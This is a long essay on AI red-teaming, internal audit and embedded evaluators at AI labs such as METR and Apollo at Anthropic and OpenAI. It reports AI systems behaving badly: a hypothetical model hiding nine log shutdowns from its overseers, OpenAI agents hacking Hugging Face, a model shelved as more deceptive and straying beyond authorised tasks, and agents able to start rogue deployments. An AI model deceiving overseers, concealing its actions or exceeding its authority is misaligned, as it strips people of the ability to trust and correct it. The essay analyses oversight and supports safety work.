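The two companies' papers don't report how often product teams reject a finding, how long a fix usually takes or who can delay a release. Of Microsoft's five case studies, only the one about the video service describes a fix. The authors also chose which cases to publish. Gillespie and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, write that it is unclear how many of the problems found by red teams have led to any mitigation. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Ahmad and colleagues partly concede the point, since they want outsiders to set thresholds and companies to be accountable for the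 risks that testers discover.

### "They want the blue team to win"

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including technology company employees, contractors and university researchers. Testing often began after developers had built the product, and occasionally just before its release. At that stage, a serious finding meant expensive rework.

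One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the testers should let the "blue team", the people defending the system, win because it would save a lot of trouble later. Another contractor said of managers, "They want the blue team to win." He had tested weather-prediction software, and his team generated fake disaster reports that managers liked enough to consider using in social media promotion. Then the testers got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI system, a flaw the defenders could not fix. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

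The same testers worked on the same product throughout, so group identity can't easily explain why managers turned against them. By then, the finding had become expensive to act on. This fits the evidence that conflicting interests usually explain more of such resistance than group loyalty does. However, the account is one person's memory of a dispute, and nobody interviewed his managers.

In another case, a red team had more leverage. A tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up said that the first results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. This put the company under a lot of pressure, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. But the director couldn't get the app into the store by persuading the red team to relax, because Apple set the requirements. Ahmad and colleagues' outside thresholds might give an AI red team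 similar leverage.

Managers can also limit what red teams find by narrowing what they test. One interviewee monitored an AI system that writes comments on a social media platform, and his team discussed only the banned keywords on its list. Another received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and tried to make a government chatbot repeat them. Testers who work only from such a list would not discover that a model hides its shutdowns. An interviewee at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst.

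These accounts probably don't describe every AI company. Ren and colleagues found some of their interviewees through other interviewees, more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and several worked under Chinese content rules. But none of them had to get an employer's approval for a published case study.

| | Microsoft's paper | OpenAI's paper | Interviews in China |
|---|---|---|---|
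| Who sets the scope | The red team, working back from possible harm | Internal teams first, then outside experts | Often managers, clients or a list of banned terms |
| When testers join | In repeated rounds, for the Phi-3 language models | Any time from an early snapshot to after release | Often once the product exists |
| Who gets the findings | Product teams | Staff who set policies and build automated tests | Managers and the developers who defend the system |
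| Who can delay a release | Not stated | Not stated | Managers, who may stop the tests instead |

Practitioners disagree about when red teams should start. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants in red-teaming events. Most of the practitioners thought red-teaming worked best before release but after other checks, once the product's purpose was clear. One said her team did it only for major releases, because testing every small change would cost too much and slow down experiments. Ren and colleagues want red-teaming throughout development, so that testers find design flaws while they are still cheap to fix. A company can do both, with a few testers on early versions and a full exercise near the end. But the late exercise is useful only if managers are willing to delay the release.

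Starting early also brings testers closer to developers. One person interviewed by Ren and colleagues thought that red teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model attacked it where the developers expected, and became less creative. Singh and colleagues heard similar worries about complacency, but also that testers with too little familiarity don't know where to look. They write that a team has to strike a balance between "institutional capture and institutional irrelevance", a phrase from Micah Zenko, who has written a history of red teams.

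### Junior staff, contractors and distress

A red team's rank can matter as much as its evidence. Ren and colleagues describe one project in which six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another in which the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who thinks the nine hidden shutdowns are significant is unlikely to win an argument with the engineer who designed the logging program, even if the intern is right.

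Skill can make up for some of this. The contractor whose boss wanted the defenders to win also worked out how to use ChatGPT to turn one piece of misinformation into many convincing versions. His colleagues adopted the method, and the red team began to lead the exercises.

Gillespie and colleagues treat red-teaming as labour, and expect it to develop as content moderation did at social media companies. Those companies first had their own staff decide what to remove, and later relied on contractors. Some AI companies already outsource red-teaming, often overseas. Others consult experts and offer them prestige or free use of a model instead of money. For an early project, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly".

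Contractors are in a weak position to insist on a finding. They have less job protection than employees, and many leave when the project ends, so they may never learn whether anyone acted on their report. Singh and colleagues interviewed an academic who had tested models for several companies and found the work mutually beneficial. But she said that she didn't depend on it for a living, and that it would be different for people who did.

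Red teaming can also be distressing. A tester may have to think like a harasser or a sex trafficker, invent a plan and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues warn of moral injury, the distress people feel when they act against their own moral code, even for a good purpose. The risk is greater for people who test for abuse than for those who read software logs.

Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support. At one, managers gradually gave women the job of checking AI-generated pornography after men complained or left. The managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit.

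Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers need mental health resources and ways to step back from disturbing material. Offering a therapist may not be enough, since people with insecure jobs or strict performance targets may be afraid to use one. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers of a public red-teaming event for treating unused therapists as a sign that nobody needed them. They think support from others who do the same work is among the most effective remedies. Such support might also help a company keep testers who remember which failures the developers promised to fix.

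### What software testers learned

Software companies faced many of these problems long before anyone tested a language model. Cohen, Birkin and colleagues (2004), in *Managing Conflict in Software Testing*, traced conflict between testers and developers to the testing process, the people involved and the organisation around them. Testers look for faults in work that somebody else is proud of. Because they usually test near the end of a project, they lose time when programmers run late and are then blamed for delaying the release. Many companies also treat testing as a lesser job than programming.

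*Sources of conflict between developers and testers in software development* (Zhang, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) examines the conflict from both sides and lists communication among its causes. A vague or scornful report of a fault can start a quarrel that the fault alone wouldn't have caused.

Practitioners mostly favour modest remedies, such as bringing testers in early, treating testing as a profession with its own skills, and agreeing on procedures before disagreements arise. This advice comes from experience, not from trials comparing companies that adopted these remedies with companies that didn't.

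The most useful procedure for an AI red team may be to agree with developers beforehand on what counts as a failure. Developers who learn of the nine shutdowns can say that the model was sensibly working around a broken program. If both teams had agreed a month earlier that a model must always report switching off a log, they would only have to check whether it did. The red team could also borrow the format Ahmad and colleagues describe for outside testers, who record the prompt, the output, a risk level and the reasons for that rating. A developer who disagrees can then dispute a specific reason instead of criticizing the tester's attitude.

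### When disagreeing is the job

Readers may take even a careful report less seriously if they know its author is paid to find fault. Organisations have long assigned people to disagree. Gillespie and colleagues mention the Catholic Church's "Devil's Advocate", who from the thirteenth century argued against candidates for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this kind of role-play with real disagreement in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001).

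In one experiment, groups discussed a problem with someone who either truly disagreed with the majority or was playing devil's advocate. The true dissenter did more to stimulate original thinking, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate actually held the view they were arguing. Sincerity alone therefore wasn't enough, perhaps because a person who has been told to disagree takes no social risk by doing so.

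A red team member may be in the same position as that sincere devil's advocate. The tester may believe that nine hidden shutdowns are dangerous, but developers can tell themselves that a red team would say that about anything. However, the experiment was about arguments, and a red team also has transcripts, which can show that a model switched off its log whatever the tester's motives were. Developers are more likely to discount the tester's judgements, such as whether to call the behaviour "significant".

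A red team's judgements are more informative if it sometimes gives good news. Suppose one team grades 45 of its 50 findings as significant and another grades 8 of 50 that way. A manager with time to read ten reports learns little from the first team's grades but can read everything the second team considers significant. The second team may be too lenient, so someone should occasionally regrade a sample of its findings. Managers can also let testers choose some of their own targets so that they can pursue what worries them.

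Disagreement has drawbacks, and researchers have tried to work out when its benefits outweigh them. They distinguish disputes about the task, such as how to interpret an experiment, from personal disputes, such as dislike or resentment. In *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart (2003) pooled earlier studies and found that teams with more of either kind performed worse, although many researchers had expected task disputes to help. The average correlation with performance was −0.23 for task disputes and −0.22 for personal ones.

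Nine years later, *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012), by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn, reviewed 116 studies covering almost 9,000 groups. It again found that personal disputes were associated with worse performance, but task disputes on average made almost no difference. The results for task disputes were better in studies where they didn't tend to occur alongside personal ones, and in studies that measured the quality of decisions or financial results instead of general performance.

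The later review is the better guide because it covers many more studies, and a red team exists mainly to improve decisions. It gives reason to think that arguments about evidence needn't do harm if they stay about evidence, but not that more arguing is better. But most of the studies in both reviews measured conflict and performance without changing either, so some teams may have argued because they were already failing. The disputes were also within teams, whereas a red team and a product team have different bosses and goals.

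Managers can still act on the distinction. When developers say the test was unrealistic, they are disputing the task, and a rerun under better conditions may settle the dispute. No test can settle a complaint that the red team just wants attention, so a manager who hears one should ask which of the 200 runs the developers think the red team misread. The manager should likewise ask for specifics when a tester responds to a question about the method by accusing the developers of not caring about safety.

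### Two releases at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers of a new model, o3, had less than a week. People who had worked on GPT-4 said they had spent six months testing it, and one recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

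Automation can do in an hour testing that once took a person weeks, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests. It helps less with finding failures nobody has thought of. Ahmad and colleagues recommend human testers where good benchmarks don't exist yet. A team with less than a week can run the tests it already has, but may have no time to investigate a strange result, and developers have even less time to respond.

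In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on September 28. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI later said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

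This is strong evidence that bad test results can stop a release at a leading lab, at least when the results fall short of a standard the company has already set. It may also have helped that Jain, who announced the decision, knew the work first-hand. Ahmad and colleagues thanked Jain in 2024 for work on red teaming and related evaluations.

The delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI had become more willing to listen to its testers. The 2025 complaints were about how long testers had, while the 2026 decision was about what managers did with the results. A company could give testers too little time and still act on what they found. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because few customers want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A better test of the red team's influence would be how the company handles a model that customers would love but that fails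 a safety test. Outsiders don't know whether the red team recommended the delay or whether anyone argued against it.

### A line to the board

A company that sets its own standards can also lower them, and a red team that reports to the managers responsible for the release may be unable to object. An internal audit function is meant to address such problems by having staff who check whether the organisation's controls work and report to the board of directors. Publicly listed companies and financial firms commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for AI labs, building on an earlier proposal by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett.

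Internal auditors could pick 20 findings from the past year, including the nine shutdowns, and follow each one through the company without having to repeat the red team's tests. They would ask who received it, whether anybody changed the grade and why, what the developers did, and whether the people who approved the release had seen it. This would give the board the information that Microsoft and OpenAI left out of their papers.

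Gomez and colleagues propose letting internal auditors examine models, the systems around them and how the company makes decisions. Checks on decision-making are the cheapest and stay valid the longest, but they can miss technical failures. In 2017, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, yet it left a known vulnerability unpatched and attackers exploited it. An auditor who reads only the minutes of an AI lab's safety committee could miss a similar failure.

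The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The companies can choose who does the checking.

Auditors employed by the company would know it well and could examine its secrets without taking them outside, but outsiders might object that the company was judging itself. An auditor recruited from a safety team might also have to judge a control they had designed, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period. They prefer a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. The head of audit could keep the most sensitive material inside the company, while outsiders, such as the embedded evaluators some labs now host, add expertise and credibility.

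The pace of releases is a harder problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a company that audits itself once a year would release about three models between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, roughly half the time between releases. Internal audit is therefore better suited to finding out whether managers regularly ignore the red team than to stopping the release of a single dangerous model. More frequent audits would also take safety staff away from their work to answer auditors' questions.

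Nobody has yet shown that internal audit makes AI companies safer, and Schuett himself expected difficulties. The job needs rare technical skills, and independence is hard to preserve in a company run by its founders. Directors who defer to a founder may ignore the auditor's bad news as easily as managers did, though they would find it harder to say afterwards that they hadn't known.

The auditor could also run a survey like Boeing's on undue pressure and give the board the answers without names. But in a team of six, a manager could probably guess who had complained.

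## What have evaluators embedded in AI labs been able to say?

Embedded evaluators have their own employer, so a lab's managers can't punish them through pay or promotion. But what they can tell the public still depends on the lab's terms of access, which have changed quickly. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. By November 2026, METR had people working inside Anthropic who could publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company could still remove much of their evidence.

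| | Access and length of stay | What the company could remove | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information, over one month | Any non-public information about itself | A public report on the industry |
| METR at OpenAI, August | Three people on the premises, six days in total | Non-public information | An account of how AI agents behaved in one incident |
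| METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, October | The internal version of the report, with no stay | Anything, including the whole review | The review, with nothing removed |
| METR at Anthropic, November | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, for eleven weeks | Any non-public information | Conclusions, without most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people for four months | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports to come |

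### A month with four companies

The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report* ran from mid-February to mid-March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see the raw chain of thought, and told it how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which of their secrets it could disclose. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

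To maintain good working relationships, METR let companies withdraw without public notice, contested few redactions, left out some unflattering claims and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

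All these choices favoured the companies, so the resulting errors don't cancel out. A company with alarming results had the most reason to withdraw, but some of the four might never have joined without the option to leave quietly, so METR may have been right to offer it. The missing details would have strengthened findings that were mostly unwelcome to the companies, and the lack of comparisons helped whichever company had the weakest safeguards.

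METR nevertheless stood by its claims and conclusions. The companies could not block the report, METR judged that the unmentioned redactions weren't important to its conclusions, and it said the claims it withheld were hard to defend and had little relevance to its core assessment. This is a reasonable defence of the main conclusion, that the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, because a conclusion that broad can be supported without many of the details. The defence is weaker for readers who wanted to know which company's agents were most likely to escape notice. It also relies on METR's own judgement of what was important, and the working relationships might have affected that judgement.

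A reader commented below METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in the spring, but by late September the heads of five AI companies had publicly called for embedded evaluators, and a company that drove its evaluators away would have had to explain why.

### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a better test of capture, because each compares one company's written claims with METR's opinion of them. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and gave METR further evidence in writing and in conversation. Three of the 2026 reviews show how METR's criticism developed.

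| Review | Question | Where METR agreed | Where METR objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Could Claude Opus 4.6 help cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions? | The risk was very low, though not negligible | Several supporting claims were weak |
| May | Could Opus 4.6 or a weaker model cause one by automating research? | The risk was very low | Anthropic's report did not adequately support this |
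| November | Could the models Anthropic had in July cause one by automating research? | The risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In March, METR worried most about evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own tests missed, and suspected there was more.

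The May review was harsher. METR wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Besides objecting to the survey of 16 employees, it pointed out that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research. AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and that could be dangerous too.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, which could mean either that the risk was low or that METR was not fully independent. An evaluator can easily look independent by criticising a company's argument while still endorsing its conclusion, which gives the company an endorsement to quote. But in May METR said publicly that the company's case failed on its own, which a captured evaluator would have had strong reason to avoid. A lenient reviewer could have weighed all the evidence together and reported only that it agreed.

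METR's criticism became sharper as the relationship went on. This is mildly reassuring, because the criticism should have softened if familiarity gradually makes overseers lenient. But the models also became more capable over those months, so an evaluator with a constant standard would have become more critical, and one whose standard had slipped a little might have too.

METR's agreement in March and May also depended on evidence that nobody has before a release. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for weeks without a major incident, and METR said in March that it would have been less confident without that record. An evaluator judging an unreleased model would have to rely more on the company's tests and explanations.

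METR published two versions of each review, so anyone can see what changed after Anthropic responded. One version covers Anthropic's report as METR first received it, and the other takes account of planned corrections. METR recommended that people read the earlier version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that Anthropic relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of its public report.

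### Six days at OpenAI

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which outsiders investigated. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. METR said OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the investigators mentioned.

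According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI did not pay for the work. The investigators covered June 26 to July 13, mostly the last week. They did not cover earlier episodes during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated and repaired the damage.

The evaluators could therefore tell the public what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had responded well. A company can keep a subject out of a report without redacting anything, by leaving it out of the agreement. That may not have happened here, since three people with six days would have had to leave out a lot anyway.

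METR staff have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI to stress-test the systems those companies use to monitor their own agents, as METR's *Updates* record.

A month after the Hugging Face report, Cotra (2026) argued generally for such investigations in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, speaking for herself and not for METR. She thinks it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" what companies say about losing control of AI, because the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She argues that outsiders should investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists elsewhere would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had judged every difficult question correctly.

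She expects three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's safety practices, which they find hard to discuss in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists who don't stand to profit from faster progress could join the debate over safety standards. And outsiders could evaluate the evaluators, which would make it much harder for a company to get away with hiring "overly-friendly" ones.

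The last of these is the best answer so far to the worry that friendship will bias evaluators. An evaluator who likes the developers may call nine hidden shutdowns in 200 runs a minor issue without noticing their own bias. If the transcripts are public, someone who has never met the developers can read them and object. Cotra thought the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this ideal, and told people who read it carefully that their interpretation was about as good as hers.

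### Six desks at Anthropic

Amodei promised in September to host embedded evaluators, whom he compared to bank supervisors. On October 15, Anthropic announced that the METR team had started work. The company said that publishing some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see it and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture would also act as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

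The press disagreed about which terms mattered most. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that the company would not be able to silence the six METR employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) mentioned Anthropic's power to require redactions in its first sentence. It also reported a comment by Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

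Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator can't fully meet the operational condition, because it needs the company's building, computers and permission to do the work.

Five days after the announcement, METR published a review that it had agreed to do on the old terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to small changes, mostly of wording. The team behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic had far more access, and Anthropic redacted much more of that assessment.

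### The November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of one person working for about half a year. METR took no payment but used free tokens (units of AI model usage), mostly to analyse data.

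METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR could publish conclusions like these freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right was broader than the categories described in press accounts of the October announcement, possibly because the work had begun two months earlier. Anthropic said it made the cuts to avoid helping competitors, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

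Readers can check some of the estimate. One published measure uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark tests.

| How METR measured the acceleration | Current rate of progress, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

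METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Someone with only these numbers could be fairly sure that progress had sped up but reasonably doubt that it had doubled.

A claim about the future is harder to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and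 Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

By Cotra's standard, the November assessment falls well short of the August one. The team at OpenAI had only six days but published enough for readers to form their own view. The team at Anthropic had eleven weeks and saw far more, but much of what it saw is still secret. Most of the difference is probably due to what the teams were studying. Details of how a company trains models quickly can help its competitors, whereas evidence of how agents misbehaved can embarrass it. Deeper access will often lead evaluators to material that could help competitors, so better-informed evaluators may write reports that outsiders find harder to check.

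Anthropic left at least one awkward finding unredacted, which makes its stated reason for the redactions less doubtful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of what Anthropic wrote in August. The public version described a considerable speed-up from AI that had not reached "a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

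An outsider could not have found this. METR needed access to the private version and Anthropic's permission to describe the difference. But the finding was easier for Anthropic to accept because Amodei had already argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down. A harder test would be a finding that contradicted the company's public case, for example that its safety staff had known about the nine hidden shutdowns and released the model without telling anyone.

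METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Mowshowitz was surprised that the result surprised them. The evidence may have changed the team's mind. But the team had also spent much of the autumn with people who already believed in the acceleration, and evaluators can be captured by coming to share a developer's outlook as well as by becoming lenient. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more without the redacted evidence. Not everyone who worked on the assessment agreed about the doubling, since METR attributed that view to "most" of them.

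Most people will never see these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summed up the assessment in one sentence, which reported the doubling and cited an independent monitoring group. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the rest, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then judge METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors, provided they kept the material secret and found experts to explain it.

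### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16, so the terms were available at the start of December but there were no results yet. According to details Mowshowitz collected in late November, OpenAI promised the evaluators access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different points in training.

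Apollo's task is to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

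An evaluator could refute the third claim with one clear example, but confirming it would require searching a huge number of records. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, and that list will matter most for this claim.

Apollo's terms on redaction are more specific than METR's were in November. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions. A separate rule limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI's staff.

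METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that OpenAI did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well on tasks. METR agreed to a narrower subject than at Anthropic, but it can set its own priorities within the run and examine failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The risk is that the misaligned behaviour comes from a different training run.

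Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, least resembles an independent evaluator. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible future sale still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

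A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see Transluce's report unredacted. METR's November assessment doesn't mention being shared with a similar committee. A board committee can ask why managers disagreed with a finding, even one the public can't see.

Other developers have made fewer specific commitments. In September, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella joined Amodei and Altman in calling for embedded evaluators. Google and Meta had already taken part in METR's pilot, which METR tentatively planned to repeat in late 2026, but they gave METR models and information without placing its evaluators among their staff. The work inside labs that METR lists among its 2026 updates was at Anthropic and OpenAI.

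### Five conditions and the actual terms

On September 18, soon after the chief executives' promises, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff from METR and Transluce, which have an interest in better terms for evaluators. The table compares the five conditions with what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to.

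| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control what they write | METR takes no payment but uses free tokens; Anthropic can't block publication | Apollo will report its own conclusions; Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Companies host several evaluators with different expertise and views | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Four groups, mostly working on different questions |
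| Evaluators publish methods and evidence and can speak to the board; redactions serve limited purposes and expire | METR can disclose redactions, but its summary of them gives no expiry date | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions; a board committee gets Transluce's full report |
| Companies can't retaliate over unflattering findings | METR gets its money elsewhere, but Anthropic can end its access | OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |
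| Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees | Close to an employee's | Some of the resources researchers have, depending on the task |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI meets all five, and they fall short on different ones. Anthropic offers broader access, while OpenAI has announced more precise limits on redaction, at least for Apollo, and a way for one unredacted report to reach the board.

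Even full compliance might not have changed the November assessment much. The signatories would let companies redact material to protect critical intellectual property interests, and Anthropic could argue that its methods for speeding up research qualify. This allowance has no time limit. Details of how a lab trained its models in 2026 will be much less useful to competitors in two years, but scientists could still use them to check whether METR had judged the evidence well.

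The condition on differing views is also easier to meet nominally than in practice. OpenAI has four evaluators, but if each one studies a separate subject, they will rarely disagree about the same evidence. Two teams independently grading the same nine shutdowns would reveal more about leniency than four teams that never saw each other's material. The signatories also want evaluators to report where they differ from the company's own staff, and METR's comments on Anthropic's "factor of 2" come close to doing so.

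### A source of information or a check?

SE Gyges wrote *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in mid-September, before METR's move into Anthropic was announced and the November assessment. Besides METR's social ties, SE Gyges objects to its size, finances and lack of authority. Later events support some of these objections more than others.

The objection about size is strong. SE Gyges counts about 35 METR employees against thousands at Anthropic, so the six people in the October team are about a sixth of METR's staff. A team that size can investigate one question thoroughly but can't monitor a whole company. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to grow if it can find people to hire.

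The financial objections vary in strength. An evaluator that needs millions of dollars' worth of free tokens does depend on the company that provides them. Buying the tokens would avoid the gift but send donors' money to the company under review. SE Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at RAND, a research organisation, to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to being unable to prove it. The grant is about a seventh of the $71 million, if it is included in that total. METR bans donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but this doesn't answer the objection because the ban doesn't cover investors.

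SE Gyges goes too far in accusing Amodei of a "malicious lie" for comparing METR to a bank regulator. Amodei cited the arrangement as a precedent and did not claim that METR would have a regulator's powers. But SE Gyges also makes the practical suggestion that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. The review would cost little compared with METR's budget, and readers would learn more from it than from a general statement about social ties.

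SE Gyges also expects evaluators to restrain themselves because Anthropic can remove them at any time. METR admitted to something similar during the pilot in the spring. Yet it went on to say that Anthropic's public wording was less informative than its private figures, that its models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and that most of the best evidence was missing from the published assessment. Cotra went further under her own name. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. These criticisms are harsher than evaluators would have made if their main fear had been removal.

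The argument for close access is that it let METR learn something it could not have learned otherwise. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had hardly changed. The acceleration became clear once METR included models that Anthropic had not released. An evaluator with no ties or access to Anthropic would have avoided every conflict that SE Gyges describes, but would probably have missed the acceleration.

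None of this gives METR authority, and neither set of agreements requires a company to delay a model because of an evaluator's findings. When METR and Anthropic disagree about whether a model has crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, METR can publish its opinion, but Anthropic decides what to do with the model. Apollo has warned that embedded evaluation may achieve little if findings don't influence decisions.

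## What happens to staff who connect a lab with its evaluators?

Even evaluators who have desks, laptops and the right to publish learn much of what they know from the lab's employees. In the case of the nine hidden shutdowns, for example, an engineer might have to tell them where the crash reports are. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Employees know which written procedures people actually follow.

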